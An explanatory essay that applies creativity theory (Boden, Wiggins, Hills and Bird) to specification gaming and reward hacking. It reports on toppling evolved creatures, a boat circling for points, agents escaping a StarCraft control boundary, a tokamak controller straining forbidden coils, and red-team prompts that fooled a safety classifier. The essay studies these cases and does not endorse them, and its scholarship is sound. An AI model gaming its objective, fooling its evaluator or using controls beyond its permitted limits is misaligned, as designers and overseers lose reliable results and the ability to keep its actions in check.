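# Is Loophole-Finding by Optimizers Creative? Novelty, Surprise, Value and Transformation Applied to Evolved and Learned Exploits

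## What creativity theory and specification gaming each describe

An optimizer is any process that searches for candidates that score high on an objective. Artificial evolution, for example, copies and varies a population of designs and breeds from the best of them. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Program search guided by a language model is also an optimizer. The objective is the score the process actually uses to select or train, such as a fitness function, a reward or a suite of tests. It stands in for what the designers wanted, which usually includes constraints they never wrote down.

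An optimizer's objective can differ from its designers' intent, so optimizers sometimes produce exploits, which are solutions that score high on the objective in a way that violates the intent. The gap between objective and intent that an exploit uses is a loophole. Computer scientists call the production of exploits specification gaming or reward hacking. A discovery is a solution that the designers did not anticipate but that serves their intent. Researchers have called both exploits and discoveries creative, often in the same paper. Psychologists and philosophers have their own accounts of what creativity requires, which they developed mainly with humans in mind.

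### Originality, effectiveness and surprise

Most psychologists who study creativity define it as requiring both originality and effectiveness. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger, who traced the history of this definition in 2012, called it the standard definition. Originality alone would include a random string of letters, which is almost certainly new, while effectiveness alone would include routine work such as a correct piece of long division. Writers often replace "original" with "novel", and "effective" with "useful", "functional" or "valuable". The choice of word matters much more for exploits than for a poem or a steam engine, because an exploit can be very effective at raising a score that nobody would value for its own sake.

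In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the introduction to the 2004 edition of her book *The Creative Mind*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defines a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable. She treats creativity as a matter of degree, so the useful question is how creative an idea is and in which ways. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) requires only novelty and value. Surprise is still worth keeping as a separate criterion, because an idea can be new but obvious. Patent law, for example, denies patents to new inventions that would be obvious to anyone skilled in the field.

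An idea is psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is new to the person who has it, even if others had it before. It is historically creative, or H-creative, if as far as anyone knows nobody has had it before. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Her remark is imaginative even though Shakespeare made the comparison first. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts from machine-learning researchers, describes agents that played a simple game against each other repeatedly and arrived at a form of extortion that human game theorists had identified only within the previous fifteen years. The agents had no prior knowledge of the strategy, so their discovery was P-creative, but it was not H-creative because the theorists had already found it.

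In Boden's account, an idea can surprise in three ways. It may be improbable, like a 100-to-1 outsider winning the Derby. It may fit a familiar way of thinking although nobody had noticed that it did. Or it may astonish because it had seemed impossible. Boden does not try to count the meanings of "value". Values vary between cultures and change over time, and she concludes that many arguments about creativity are disagreements about value.

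### Three kinds of creativity

Each form of surprise corresponds to a different way of having an idea. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, and the result is surprising because it is improbable. Boden's example is a newspaper cartoon showing Ken Livingstone, the first elected Mayor of London, as a newt. The cartoon made sense to readers who knew he was fond of newts. The ideas need some such link, because combining ideas at random produces many new combinations but very few worth keeping.

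The other two kinds depend on what Boden calls a conceptual space, the set of ideas that a way of thinking and its rules make possible. Painting styles, chemical theories and national cuisines each define such a space. People usually follow the rules without being able to state them, as they do with the grammar of their own language. Exploratory creativity searches within the space. For example, a street artist who draws portraits every day may find a way to catch the hint of a smile better than she had before, one that her usual style had always allowed. Boden compares this to turning off the motorway onto a small road that was always on the map but that the driver had never noticed.

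Transformational creativity changes the rules that define the space, so that people can think things they could not have thought before. A writer who keeps to the limerick form will not produce blank verse, but one who wants a new sort of limerick might change the form to allow it. Boden's scientific example is benzene. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were open strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé dropped the requirement that the string be open, and aromatic chemistry followed.

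Boden concedes that no sharp line divides exploration from transformation, because any rule change, however trivial, permits something the old rules forbade. She counts small tweaks as exploration and leaves it to judgement whether a given change is superficial or fundamental. Geraint Wiggins, who later formalized the theory, treats transformation as exploration one level up, among the rules themselves. Boden resists this because, in her view, exploration leaves all the starting rules of the space unchanged.

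### Person, process, product and setting

Psychologists also try to distinguish four things that the word "creative" can describe: a person, the person's process, the product, and the social setting that shapes and receives the product. A songwriter, her method and her song may each be creative, while the song's reputation depends on listeners and critics.

Claims about machine creativity differ in whether they focus on the product, the process or the person. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection on artificial evolution, judge mainly by the product. They call biological evolution creative at least in the sense that people would call its solutions creative if a human had made them, and they grant that evolution has neither foresight nor intentions. David Silver of DeepMind, whom Dharna and colleagues quote on the Go-playing program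 AlphaGo, focuses on the process. He considers a program that plays against itself and makes millions of "micro discoveries" to be going through a creative process. Sceptics tend to focus on the person. Boden's list of objections includes the claims that the creativity belongs to the programmer and that a machine without desires or values cannot judge what it is doing.

The setting matters because somebody has to decide what is valuable. Boden points to Ignaz Semmelweis, whose contemporaries reviled him for saying that doctors could prevent puerperal fever by washing their hands. She infers that science alone cannot identify creative ideas, since creative ideas are valuable by definition and value needs a social judgement. Two people may therefore agree on the facts about an exploit but disagree about whether it is creative, perhaps because one admires the solution while the other denies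 that there was anyone to have the idea.

### Where a loophole can lie

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Its everyday example is a student who copies another's homework and gets the right answers without learning the material. Its machine example is a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, measured when the arm was not touching the block. The agent earned the reward by flipping the red block over, which raised its bottom face, instead of doing the harder task of picking it up and placing it on the blue one.

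Dharna and colleagues similarly define reward hacking as occurring when an agent discovers an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. The standard definition of creativity also requires effectiveness, along with originality, and an unintended route will often be original. The definitions alone therefore imply that exploits and creative products overlap, provided "effective" can mean effective at getting reward.

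Dharna and colleagues distinguish loopholes in the reward from loopholes in the environment, the simulator or physical setting in which the agent acts. A reward loophole exists when the scoring rules don't capture the point of the task, so the agent can do something that counts as success without doing what the designers intended. With an environment loophole, the score may be sensible, but a bug or an omission lets the agent bypass the challenge. Designers usually repair the first kind by rewriting the reward, and the second by fixing the bug or enforcing a constraint they had left unstated.

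The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark in which teams of agents fight small battles inside the video game StarCraft II, had one loophole in its reward and another in its environment. The designers rewarded damage to enemy units, including damage to their shields, which some units regrow over time. The agents learned to leave these enemies alive, let the shields recover and strike again. In experiments without this reward, the agents ran out of the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI, a fairly competent player, then took over the units and won the battles. The designers closed this second loophole by changing how the environment handled its boundary.

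Dharna and colleagues add that the episode would have counted as a reward loophole if the designers had instead penalised the agents whenever the built-in AI took over. They call the boundary fuzzy because reward and environment jointly specify a task. Their division is useful for identifying what the designers had to fix, but less reliable for describing what an agent did, since the same behaviour can change category depending on which fix the designers choose.

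### The creatures that fell over

*Evolving Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) describes one of the best-known experiments in artificial evolution. Karl Sims, a computer-graphics researcher, bred simulated animals using the general scheme of a genetic algorithm. The program built each candidate from a coded description, scored it, and made the next generation by copying, mutating and combining the descriptions of the best. According to Lehman and colleagues, the creatures had bodies of connected blocks and simple neural networks that drove their joints, and the body and control system evolved together. The resulting creatures could walk, swim and jump.

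In the early runs on land, Sims scored each creature by its average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. He hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motion, but the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid instead. They fell over at the start of a trial, which turned the potential energy of their height into speed, and some somersaulted to extend the movement.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why falling paid. Take a thin, rigid tower 10 m high, which topples sideways without sliding. Its centre of mass starts above the base and ends up 5 m to one side. Over ten seconds,

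5 m ÷ 10 s = 0.5 m/s.

A creature that walks steadily at 0.3 m/s covers only 3 m in the same time, so the tower outscores it and leaves more offspring. The tower is also easy to improve. Every extra metre of height shifts the centre of mass by another half metre and adds 0.05 m/s to the score, whereas the beginnings of a leg may add nothing.

With the same numbers, lengthening the trial to twenty seconds would reduce the tower's average speed to 0.25 m/s and let the walker win, but any tower above 12 m would still beat the walker. Sims instead let the creature use up the potential energy of its starting posture before the program began to reward motion.

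Falling over is correct physics, so this loophole was in the score. Other loopholes in the same project were in the simulator. When Sims evolved swimmers, some twitched small body parts so quickly that errors built up in the program's approximation of motion and propelled them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Sims warned that evolving creatures would inevitably find and exploit any bug in a simulation. His web page on the project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, includes a reel of "bloopers" showing what he calls unexpected methods of cheating.

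### The boat that never finished

The standard example from reinforcement learning is a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent the company trained on it. Most people think the aim is to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

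The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, reaching them each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. But it scored on average 20 percent more than human players, and more than a boat can score by completing the course normally. The comparison with human players may not be a fair measure of skill, because people who think they are in a race are presumably not playing for points.

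Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as a shaping reward, an intermediate reward that designers add to guide learning. In OpenAI's account, the points were the game's score, which the researchers adopted as a stand-in for winning. This difference affects whose objective the agent satisfied. The game's developers laid out the targets for human players, who already assume that the goal of a race is to win. The mismatch arose when the researchers used the score for another purpose. Dharna and colleagues classify the case as a reward problem, but they also doubt that the agent would have learned to circle if the targets had been somewhere else or the course had had no lagoon.

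Clark and Amodei present the boat's behaviour as a failure mode rather than as creative, and suggest ways to avoid it, such as having the agent learn from human demonstrations or feedback. The praise came from people who collected such stories.

### How the two collections use the word

Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to digital evolution mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 accounts of work by more than 50 researchers. Dharna and colleagues wrote a sequel covering other parts of AI, with 26 accounts of work by over 100 researchers. Sixteen of these are newly documented, first-hand accounts from the scientists involved, and the rest come from papers, interviews and other public descriptions. Because the accounts in both collections were selected, they can't be used to estimate how often optimizers behave this way.

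Both collections cover more than exploits. Lehman and colleagues sort their accounts into four groups: fitness functions that rewarded the wrong thing, bugs that evolution exposed, results that exceeded the experimenters' expectations, and solutions that resemble those found in nature. The first two groups are largely exploits, but the experimenters often welcomed the results in the other two. Dharna and colleagues begin with superhuman play in Go and poker, then discuss reward hacking.

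The earlier collection, by Lehman and colleagues, defines "creativity" more clearly. To avoid a "semantic and philosophical quagmire", they adopt the standard definition, which requires something to be both original and effective. They define surprise separately, as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and treat it as a fact about the experimenter's subjective experience. They compare exploits to subtle loopholes in the law, which people often credit lawyers with creativity for finding. Dharna and colleagues use the word more broadly, for a capacity that can turn out well or badly. In their view, the creativity AlphaGo showed in its celebrated Move 37, a placement on the fifth line that defied what Go players learn from childhood, can appear elsewhere as reward hacking when the objective is only a rough proxy for what people care about.

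That usage may be right, but it rests on two assumptions that the theories leave open. The first is that an exploit fails the value criterion. Sims's tower was a new design and effectively raised the fitness score, but it was useless to anyone who wanted a creature that could walk. Basalla, Schneider and vom Brocke (2020), in *Creativity of Deep Learning*, require a creative artefact to fulfil the purpose its makers intended. The tower and every other exploit fail that test, but the tower meets the looser criterion of being "functional", the word Lehman and colleagues use.

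It is also unclear whether an exploit that breaks the rules of a space is transformational, the most radical kind of creativity in Boden's scheme. The tower broke a rule that Sims had in mind, that a creature travels by moving its body, but it broke no rule that his simulator enforced. The tower was therefore outside the space Sims had in mind. But if the relevant space is everything the program allowed, the tower was available from the first generation, and evolution reached it by exploring.

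## Does an exploit have value, and by whose standard?

Someone who thinks Sims's tower was too useless to be creative could argue as follows:

1. Creativity requires value.
2. The relevant value is service to designer intent.
3. An exploit, by definition, fails that intent.
4. Therefore no exploit is creative.

The conclusion follows from the premises no matter how ingenious the exploit was or what process produced it. Basalla and colleagues accept something close to the first two premises. The argument would also explain why it can seem odd to praise the CoastRunners boat for circling a lagoon. But philosophers disagree about whether creativity requires value and, if it does, what kind.

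### Does creativity require value?

In *Creativity Without Value*, Hills and Bird (2018) argue that a creative product need not be valuable. They consider three kinds of value it might need and find counterexamples to each. It need not be good in itself, because a serial killer can devise ingenious ways to murder people, and his ingenuity only makes the murders worse. It need not be good of its kind, because a torturer may invent a variation on the rack that kills too quickly to be useful for torture, yet inventing it still took creativity. It also need not satisfy its maker, as in the case of Brahms, who burned many of his compositions.

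Hills and Bird's example of Gottlob Frege is closer to an exploit, because it concerns ingenious work that failed at its purpose. In his *Grundgesetze*, Frege tried to derive mathematics from the laws of logic, but his system contained a contradiction. The failure inspired Bertrand Russell and others to do better. Hills and Bird consider this influence irrelevant to Frege's creativity, and think he would have been creative in writing the book even if he had never published it.

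They also argue that people can recognise creativity without assessing value, but their example shows this only for some kinds of value. The Britannia Bridge of 1850 had to carry trains and leave room for ships, and its engineer met both needs with two rectangular wrought-iron tubes. This raised the longest wrought-iron span from 10 metres to 140. An observer can see that the design was creative without deciding whether the bridge was beautiful or whether the island of Anglesey benefited from a railway. But she does need to know that the tubes solved the engineering problem, and that is a judgement of success.

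Hills and Bird also appeal to the astronomer William Herschel, who discovered Uranus and infrared radiation but believed that the Moon was rather like the English countryside and that the Sun had a cool, inhabited surface. They find it implausible that one trait produced his good ideas and a different trait produced the bad ones. Dharna and colleagues make a parallel claim about machines when they write that the same optimization process drives both breakthroughs and exploits. A defender of the value requirement can accept both claims and still hold that a creative person may produce some things that are not creative, just as an archer's skill helps to explain her near misses without making them hits.

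The usual argument that creativity requires value comes from Immanuel Kant, who remarked that there can be "original nonsense". If nonsense can be original but not creative, creativity must require more than originality. Hills and Bird reply that this further requirement need not be value, and they propose imagination instead. On their account, a creative person has many new ideas that come from the imagination and is motivated to carry them through.

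This account removes the first premise of the argument against exploits, but it doesn't show that exploits are creative. Hills and Bird describe imagination as a search through a space of possibilities, and an evolutionary algorithm does generate many new candidates. But they also hold that imagining something involves representing it, and it is far from clear that a mutated genome represents a tower to anyone. An opponent of creative exploits could therefore give up the value requirement and still argue that exploits aren't creative because they don't come from imagination.

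A companion article, *Against creativity* (2018), adds that creativity has at most instrumental value, and only in the right circumstances, which include good judgement about which new ideas are worth keeping. In an optimizer, the objective has to take the place of that judgement, and specification gaming occurs when it is a poor substitute.

Some philosophers defend the value requirement by treating "creative" as a thick term, one that both describes and evaluates. "Dogmatic" is an example, because it describes someone as holding strong beliefs and criticises how she holds them. If "creative" works in a similar way, someone who calls a crime creative concedes that it has some merit, which would explain why people often say so reluctantly. On this view, anyone who calls the tower creative should be able to say what is good about it.

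In *What is Creativity?*, the philosopher Lindsay Brainard argues that creativity always has epistemic value, the kind of value that knowledge and understanding have, even when it is useless or wicked in every other way. One of Hills and Bird's examples of a worthless idea is Nikola Tesla's thought camera. Tesla wrongly believed that a thought must produce an image on the retina, and he thought a suitable apparatus could photograph that image and project it on a screen. In Brainard's view, he still understood how mind-reading would be possible if his beliefs were true, and that understanding had value. She says the same of the serial killer, who learns how to stalk people effectively. A detective who creatively anticipates the killer's moves gains the same understanding and puts it to better use.

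Brainard's proposal keeps the value requirement but makes it easy to meet. Almost anyone who deliberately works out something new will learn something in the process, so it is hard to see what the requirement excludes that novelty does not already. The proposal also does not support the rest of the argument against exploits, because Tesla's understanding did not depend on his serving anyone's intent.

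### Whose success counts?

The second premise has some appeal when the producer is a machine. People judge a drill by whether it bores the holes they want. Similarly, if an optimizer has no purposes of its own, its designers' purposes may seem to be the only ones by which to judge its output.

The philosopher Berys Gaut, whose view Brainard discusses, holds that creative things are valuable of their kind. A creative murder, for example, is better as a murder, though it isn't good that anyone commits it. An exploit can belong to more than one kind, so its value depends on which kind we judge it as. The boat's circling was an excellent way of collecting points but a terrible way of racing. Brainard raises the same difficulty with halo braces, which can serve as medical devices or torture devices.

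Hills and Bird suggest that the relevant kind is typically the one the creator intended. This works well for a screenplay, because the same person intends it and writes it. With an exploit, the designers had the intention and the optimizer produced the result. If the designers count as the creators, the second premise follows. But then they also deserve any credit for creativity, which is odd when the result surprised them.

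In *Explicating ‘creativity’*, the philosopher Paisley Livingston defines creativity as originality in devising an effective means to some end, whether or not the end is good. He measures success by the producer's own end, and uses the high jump as an example. Valeriy Brumel set the first of his six world records in 1961 with the straddle, a familiar technique. Richard Fosbury developed a way to jump with his back to the bar and used it to win Olympic gold in 1968, though he didn't break the world record. Debbie Brill independently developed a similar jump about two years after Fosbury. All three wanted to jump as high as possible, but in Livingston's view only Fosbury and Brill were creative, because they devised a new means.

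On Livingston's account, a work can also be creative even if it frustrates other people's wishes. Luis Buñuel and Salvador Dalí made the film *Un chien andalou* partly to shock a bourgeois audience, and they succeeded by their own standard. An exploit might seem to qualify as creative in the same way, because it is a new and effective means of getting reward.

Applying Livingston's account to exploits raises two difficulties. First, he writes about agents who use a means intentionally, and it is doubtful that a falling tower intends anything. Second, his jumpers wanted to clear the bar within the rules of the event. A springboard would have taken Fosbury higher, but it would not have won him a medal. Since the jumpers' end included some constraints, the verdict on an exploit depends on how one describes the end. The boat's exploit resembles Fosbury's technique if the end was to gain as much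 reward as the software allowed, but it resembles using a springboard if the end was to gain reward by racing.

Psychologists who speak of effectiveness at the task face the same choice. Robert Sternberg and Todd Lubart, whom Hills and Bird quote, require creative work to be "adaptive concerning task constraints". They do not have to say whether this includes unstated constraints, because a human participant in an experiment can usually guess them.

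A different approach leaves the judgement to experts. In *Creativity* (1996), the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi argued that an idea counts as creative when the field, meaning gatekeepers such as critics, editors and senior researchers, accepts it into a domain such as painting or physics. Currie and Turner, in *Creativity Without Agency*, also start from the product. They judge a process by its results and do not require an agent who deserves praise or blame.

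Judging an exploit's value requires deciding which field's standard to use. Researchers who study optimizers may enjoy an exploit that specialists in walking, racing or fusion would reject. The researchers who sent anecdotes to Lehman and colleagues evidently thought their exploits worth recounting. But the editors had asked for surprising stories, and an exploit can make a good story even if it solves the task poorly.

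Serving the designer's intent is therefore one standard of value among several. The people who pay for an optimizer have good reason to apply this standard, since they need to know whether the result is useful to them. Failing it gives them a reason to reject an exploit, but doesn't show that the exploit was uncreative.

### When the score is the standard

If designer intent is too narrow a standard, we could instead judge value by the score on the objective. An exploit would then have value because it scores well, but so would everything else a successful optimizer produces.

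Reinforcement learning makes this especially clear because "value" is one of its technical terms. Lahikainen, Ady and Guckelsberger (2024), in *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes*, set out the usual mathematics before comparing it with Boden's theory. An agent moves between states by choosing actions, and each move brings a reward. Its policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The return *G* combines the rewards from some time *t* onwards, for example by adding them up. The value of a state *s* under the policy is the return the agent can expect from there:

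v_π(s) = E_π[G_t | s_t = s].

An optimal policy has at least as high a value in every state as any other policy. If this is the kind of value that creativity requires, every successful optimizer meets the requirement automatically.

Suppose a scientist uses a computer to fit a straight line to some new measurements by minimizing the total squared error. The line is probably new, and no other line is more effective by that measure, but it would be absurd to call it creative.

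The score also doesn't separate exploits from results the designers wanted. Mikayel Samvelyan, in an account that Dharna and colleagues publish, describes Rainbow Teaming, a project that used evolutionary search to find a language model's weaknesses by writing prompts that make it respond unsafely. A second model, a classifier, estimated the probability that each response was unsafe, and the search used this probability as its fitness score. Some of the resulting prompts did elicit unsafe responses. Others caused the classifier to label safe responses as unsafe, and the archive filled up with prompts that didn't work. Judged by the score, the two kinds of prompt could be equally valuable.

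A defender of the score could reply that effectiveness was never meant to exclude much, since the standard definition of creativity relies on originality to exclude routine work. The effectiveness criterion still excludes a search that finds nothing with a high score.

But an optimizer's score differs from other signs of effectiveness because the optimizer selected the candidate for that score, so citing it adds no further evidence. Readers' approval of a poem is further evidence about it because they did not produce the poem by selecting for their own approval. A separate test, such as having a person read the responses in Samvelyan's archive, would also add evidence. His team instead replaced the classifier's score as the objective with a judge that made comparisons, which proved harder to fool. That gave them better prompts, but the search still selected those prompts for the new judge's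 high ratings, so the ratings are not a separate test.

Lahikainen and colleagues use a formal version of Boden's theory that has one function for whether an idea is acceptable under the rules and another for how valuable it is. An idea can therefore be valuable but against the rules. The theory doesn't settle what the value function should measure. The researchers found eleven possible ways to match the parts of a reinforcement learner to the parts of the theory, so a theorist who equates value with reward needs to defend that choice.

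### The tokamak controller

A fusion experiment shows that the third premise, that an exploit fails designer intent, follows from the definition of an exploit only in a weaker form than the argument needs.

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnetic coils hold a plasma that, according to Physics World's *AI keeps fusion plasma in check*, reaches hundreds of millions of degrees. The plasma is unstable, and without constant control it would touch the wall, lose its energy and damage the vessel. Physicists at the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne had spent years developing a system that estimated the plasma's state and adjusted each coil with its own conventional feedback controller. DeepMind wanted to replace this system with one neural network that would read the sensors and directly set 19 control signals 10,000 times a second. Martin Riedmiller of DeepMind described the experiment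 in an interview with the podcast TalkRL.

The team trained the network in a simulator because experiments on the real machine lasted only a second or two and could be run only a few times a day. The reward rose as the plasma's outer boundary got closer to a target shape. Riedmiller's group prefers to use as little prior knowledge as possible, so they did not first train the network to imitate the existing controllers. Imitation would presumably have passed on the engineers' habits, including which coils they left unused.

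The first controller that worked on the real machine kept the plasma stable for two seconds. The physicists had doubted that this was possible and, in Riedmiller's telling, looked at the results in awe. But the controller had relied partly on auxiliary coils meant for a different purpose, and using them this way put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. A human engineer would have known to avoid this, but the DeepMind team did not know about the problem, so they had not trained the controller to avoid it. The physicists agreed that the controller had found a new strategy, but asked the team not to use it again in case it broke something. According to Dharna and colleagues, the team then removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it, and the new version controlled the plasma without the strain.

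The controller kept the plasma stable, as everyone involved wanted, but by a means that some of its designers would have forbidden. That made it an exploit, though it still served a large part of their intent. "Fails that intent" can mean that a solution violates some part of what the designers wanted, or that it does nothing they wanted. The definition guarantees only the first, which is too weak to support the argument.

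Changing the definition doesn't repair the argument. Krakovna and colleagues' definition of specification gaming covers only cases that miss the intended outcome, so all of them fail the intent in the stronger sense, at least regarding the outcome. But the tokamak controller achieved the outcome, so it no longer counts as specification gaming and the argument doesn't apply to it. Dharna and colleagues avoid this problem by treating broken constraints separately from task failures, and the controller broke a constraint.

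The controller may have failed the intent as a whole, since nobody wants two seconds of stable plasma if it breaks the reactor. But as Brainard points out in defending the value requirement, something can be bad all things considered without being bad in every way. A critic who insists that only the overall verdict counts would also have to deny that a prototype that works but is too dangerous to use can be creative, and few people would accept that.

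It is also unclear whose intent the controller violated. The DeepMind team wrote the reward, and the physicists knew what the coils could withstand. If only the people who wrote the reward count as designers, the controller violated no constraint they had in mind at the time. Its behavior counts as an exploit only if designer intent includes what the physicists knew but had not mentioned.

### Who owns the information in an exploit?

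An exploit might also have value to researchers as information, even if it has none as a solution. Sims could learn from his twitching swimmers that errors were building up in his simulation, and the tokamak team learned of a mechanical limit. Riedmiller adds that the controller's strategy gave the physicists a new insight into the physics, though he does not say what it was.

Hills and Bird's remarks about Frege suggest that this value belongs to someone other than the optimizer. If inspiring Russell doesn't make Frege creative, giving a programmer insight into a bug doesn't make an exploit creative. An ordinary software crash can be just as informative, and it isn't usually called creative. Brainard's account suggests the same, because the understanding she has in mind belongs to the agent who explores. Training changed the boat's network so that it circled the lagoon, but Clark and Amodei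 were the ones who understood that points were a poor substitute for winning the race.

An exploit is good evidence, however. A crash may have many causes, but an optimizer searches for whatever raises the score, so its exploits tend to show exactly where the score differs from what the designers wanted. Someone still has to notice and interpret an exploit to learn from it. If Sims had left the twitching swimmers running overnight and deleted them unseen, they would have had the same features but taught nobody anything.

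The answer changes when the designers are looking for faults. Samvelyan's team wanted prompts that would defeat the target model's safeguards, so a prompt that did this was what they intended, and only one that defeated the classifier was an exploit of their search. Both kinds of prompt were text that a language model handled badly, and they differed only in whether the team had meant to attack that model.

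### Three cases and three evaluators

The table applies three standards of value to the cases. The expert verdicts on the boat and the creature are estimates of what a specialist would think. The verdict on the tokamak controller comes from the physicists, as Riedmiller reports it, but they were partners in the project and so not entirely outsiders.

| Case | By the objective | By designer intent | By an outside expert |
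|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners boat | Valuable: it scored about 20 percent more than human players | Not valuable: it never finished the course | Worthless as racing, though useful to a researcher as a warning about scores |
| Toppling creature | Valuable: it had a high average ground velocity | Not valuable: it fell over instead of walking | Worthless to an animator who needs a walking animal |
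| Tokamak controller | Valuable: it kept the plasma close to the target shape | Mixed: the outcome was what the designers wanted, but the means put the machine at risk | Mixed: it was a new strategy and gave a physical insight, but was too dangerous to repeat |

In the objective column, all three cases get the same verdict, as the triviality objection predicts. The designer-intent column is more informative and shows the limits of the definitional argument. Anyone who holds that creativity requires serving the designer's intent must deny that the boat and the creature were creative. But the argument gives no reason to prefer that view to Livingston's or Brainard's, and even people who hold it can't use the argument to dismiss the tokamak controller, which gave its designers much of what they wanted.

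Naming the evaluator would resolve some disputes about whether an exploit is creative, because one side may be thinking of the score and the other of the task. It would not resolve all of them, because the same evaluators can be divided in their own judgment. The physicists in Lausanne valued one controller's strategy as physics but refused to have it on their machine.

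## Boden's theory written as sets, with a worked example

Boden describes a conceptual space as a disciplined way of thinking that a social group knows and values. Read literally, this description can't account for a dull sonnet that obeys every rule of the form, because it implies that everything inside the space is valuable. The tokamak controller's strategy, on the other hand, broke a rule and still did much of its job. To describe such cases, a theory needs separate criteria for whether an idea follows the rules and whether it is good.

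Wiggins made this separation in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (2006) by rewriting Boden's theory in terms of sets. Researchers call the result the Creative Systems Framework. Wiggins used it in *A Framework for Description, Analysis and Comparison of Creative Systems* (2019) to describe the development of art music from the tenth century to the twentieth. Ritchie's *A closer look at creativity as search* (2012) restated the definitions in a simpler notation, which Lahikainen and colleagues also use.

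### The parts of a creative system

The framework begins with a universe, U, that contains every possible concept. Concepts include theorems and political systems as well as poems and paintings. They can also be unfinished, or even empty, like a blank canvas; the empty concept is written ⊤. Strictly speaking, a creative system finds concepts that were already in U rather than making new ones. Every conceptual space must be smaller than U, because otherwise exploration could in principle reach every concept and transformation would add nothing.

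A particular system has four parts:

- P is the set of possibilities it deals with, such as all finite sequences of words and punctuation.
- N, the acceptability function, gives each concept in P a number from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the norms of its kind.
- V, the evaluation function, gives each concept a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is.
- Q, the traversal strategy, is the method of search. It takes a list of concepts and returns another list, and it may consult N and V in doing so.

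The conceptual space, C, contains the concepts that are acceptable enough, meaning those that N rates above some threshold α:

C = {c ∈ P : N(c) > α}.

Similarly, for any set of concepts X, the valued part of X contains those that V rates above a threshold β:

V^{>β}(X) = {c ∈ X : V(c) > β}.

Wiggins and Ritchie set both thresholds at 0.5. Ritchie's example is McGonagall, a program that writes poems with a genetic algorithm. Its grammar serves as N and determines whether a text is well formed. Its scores for rhythm and for closeness to an intended meaning serve as V, and the genetic algorithm is Q.

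Applying Q again and again, starting from the empty concept, gives the set of reachable concepts:

Reach = ⋃_{n≥0} elements(Q(N,V)ⁿ(⊤)),

where "elements" unpacks a list into the concepts on it. In an evolutionary algorithm, the list is the population and each application of Q is a generation. Because Q can draw on several items of the list at once, it can represent breeding from two parents as well as mutation of one.

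Wiggins's main complaint about Boden is that she doesn't clearly separate N, the rules that define what belongs in a space, from Q, the rules for moving around in it. An expert organist and a beginning student of harmony may both try to harmonize a tune in the style of Bach. They share N, since the same harmonies are correct for both, but the organist can reach harmonizations at sight that the student can't reach at all. A concept can therefore satisfy N even if a given creator's Q doesn't lead to it.

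Conversely, Q need not depend on N. An optimizer's search follows the score, so norms that its designers never wrote into the program usually don't constrain it.

### Aberration and uninspiration

Wiggins calls it aberration when a search reaches concepts outside the conceptual space. He chose the disapproving word deliberately, to reflect the hostility that the artistic world often shows to changes in accepted styles. The aberrant concepts form the set

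B = Reach \ C,

that is, everything in Reach that is not in C. If B is empty, there is no aberration. Otherwise its type depends on how many of the aberrant concepts have value:

- Perfect aberration: all of them do, so V^{>β}(B) = B.
- Productive aberration: some do and some don't, so V^{>β}(B) is neither empty nor the whole of B.
- Pointless aberration: none do, so V^{>β}(B) = ∅.

Uninspiration is a lack of valued concepts, and its type depends on where they are missing:

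- Generative uninspiration: the search can't reach any, so V^{>β}(Reach) = ∅.
- Conceptual uninspiration: the conceptual space contains none, so V^{>β}(C) = ∅.
- Hopeless uninspiration: there are none among all the possibilities, so V^{>β}(P) = ∅.

A hopeless system is also uninspired in the other two ways, since C and Reach both lie within P.

Wiggins suggests a response to each condition. Perfect aberration calls for widening the rules to admit the new concepts. Productive aberration calls for widening the rules to admit the valued concepts and changing the search so that it stops producing the rest. Pointless aberration requires changing only the search. Generative uninspiration usually also calls for changing the search, because it covers the wrong area. Conceptual uninspiration means that the rules and the evaluation don't match, so one of them has to change. A hopeless system needs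 its designer to intervene.

Boden's example of benzene illustrates this. The chemists' N excluded rings of carbon atoms, but their V depended on whether a theory explained the chemical data, not on the shape of the molecule. Kekulé's ring was therefore both unacceptable and valuable, and chemists changed N to include it. They could do so without much argument about V because they already agreed on it.

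### Five gaits

With an exploit, the designers' V may differ from the optimizer's. Suppose a designer wants a simulated animal that can walk and scores candidates by speed, as Sims did. The search can reach five gaits. In the invented numbers below, N is how readily she would accept the gait as walking. V by objective is the gait's speed, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and V by intent is how glad she would be to have an animal that moved that way.

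| Gait | N | V by objective | V by intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Gallop | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Topple | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Glide on a physics bug | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Crawl on the back | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

With both thresholds at 0.5, the conceptual space contains only the shuffle and the gallop. The shuffle is acceptable but not valuable, like the dull sonnet. The other three gaits are aberrant:

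B = {topple, glide, crawl}.

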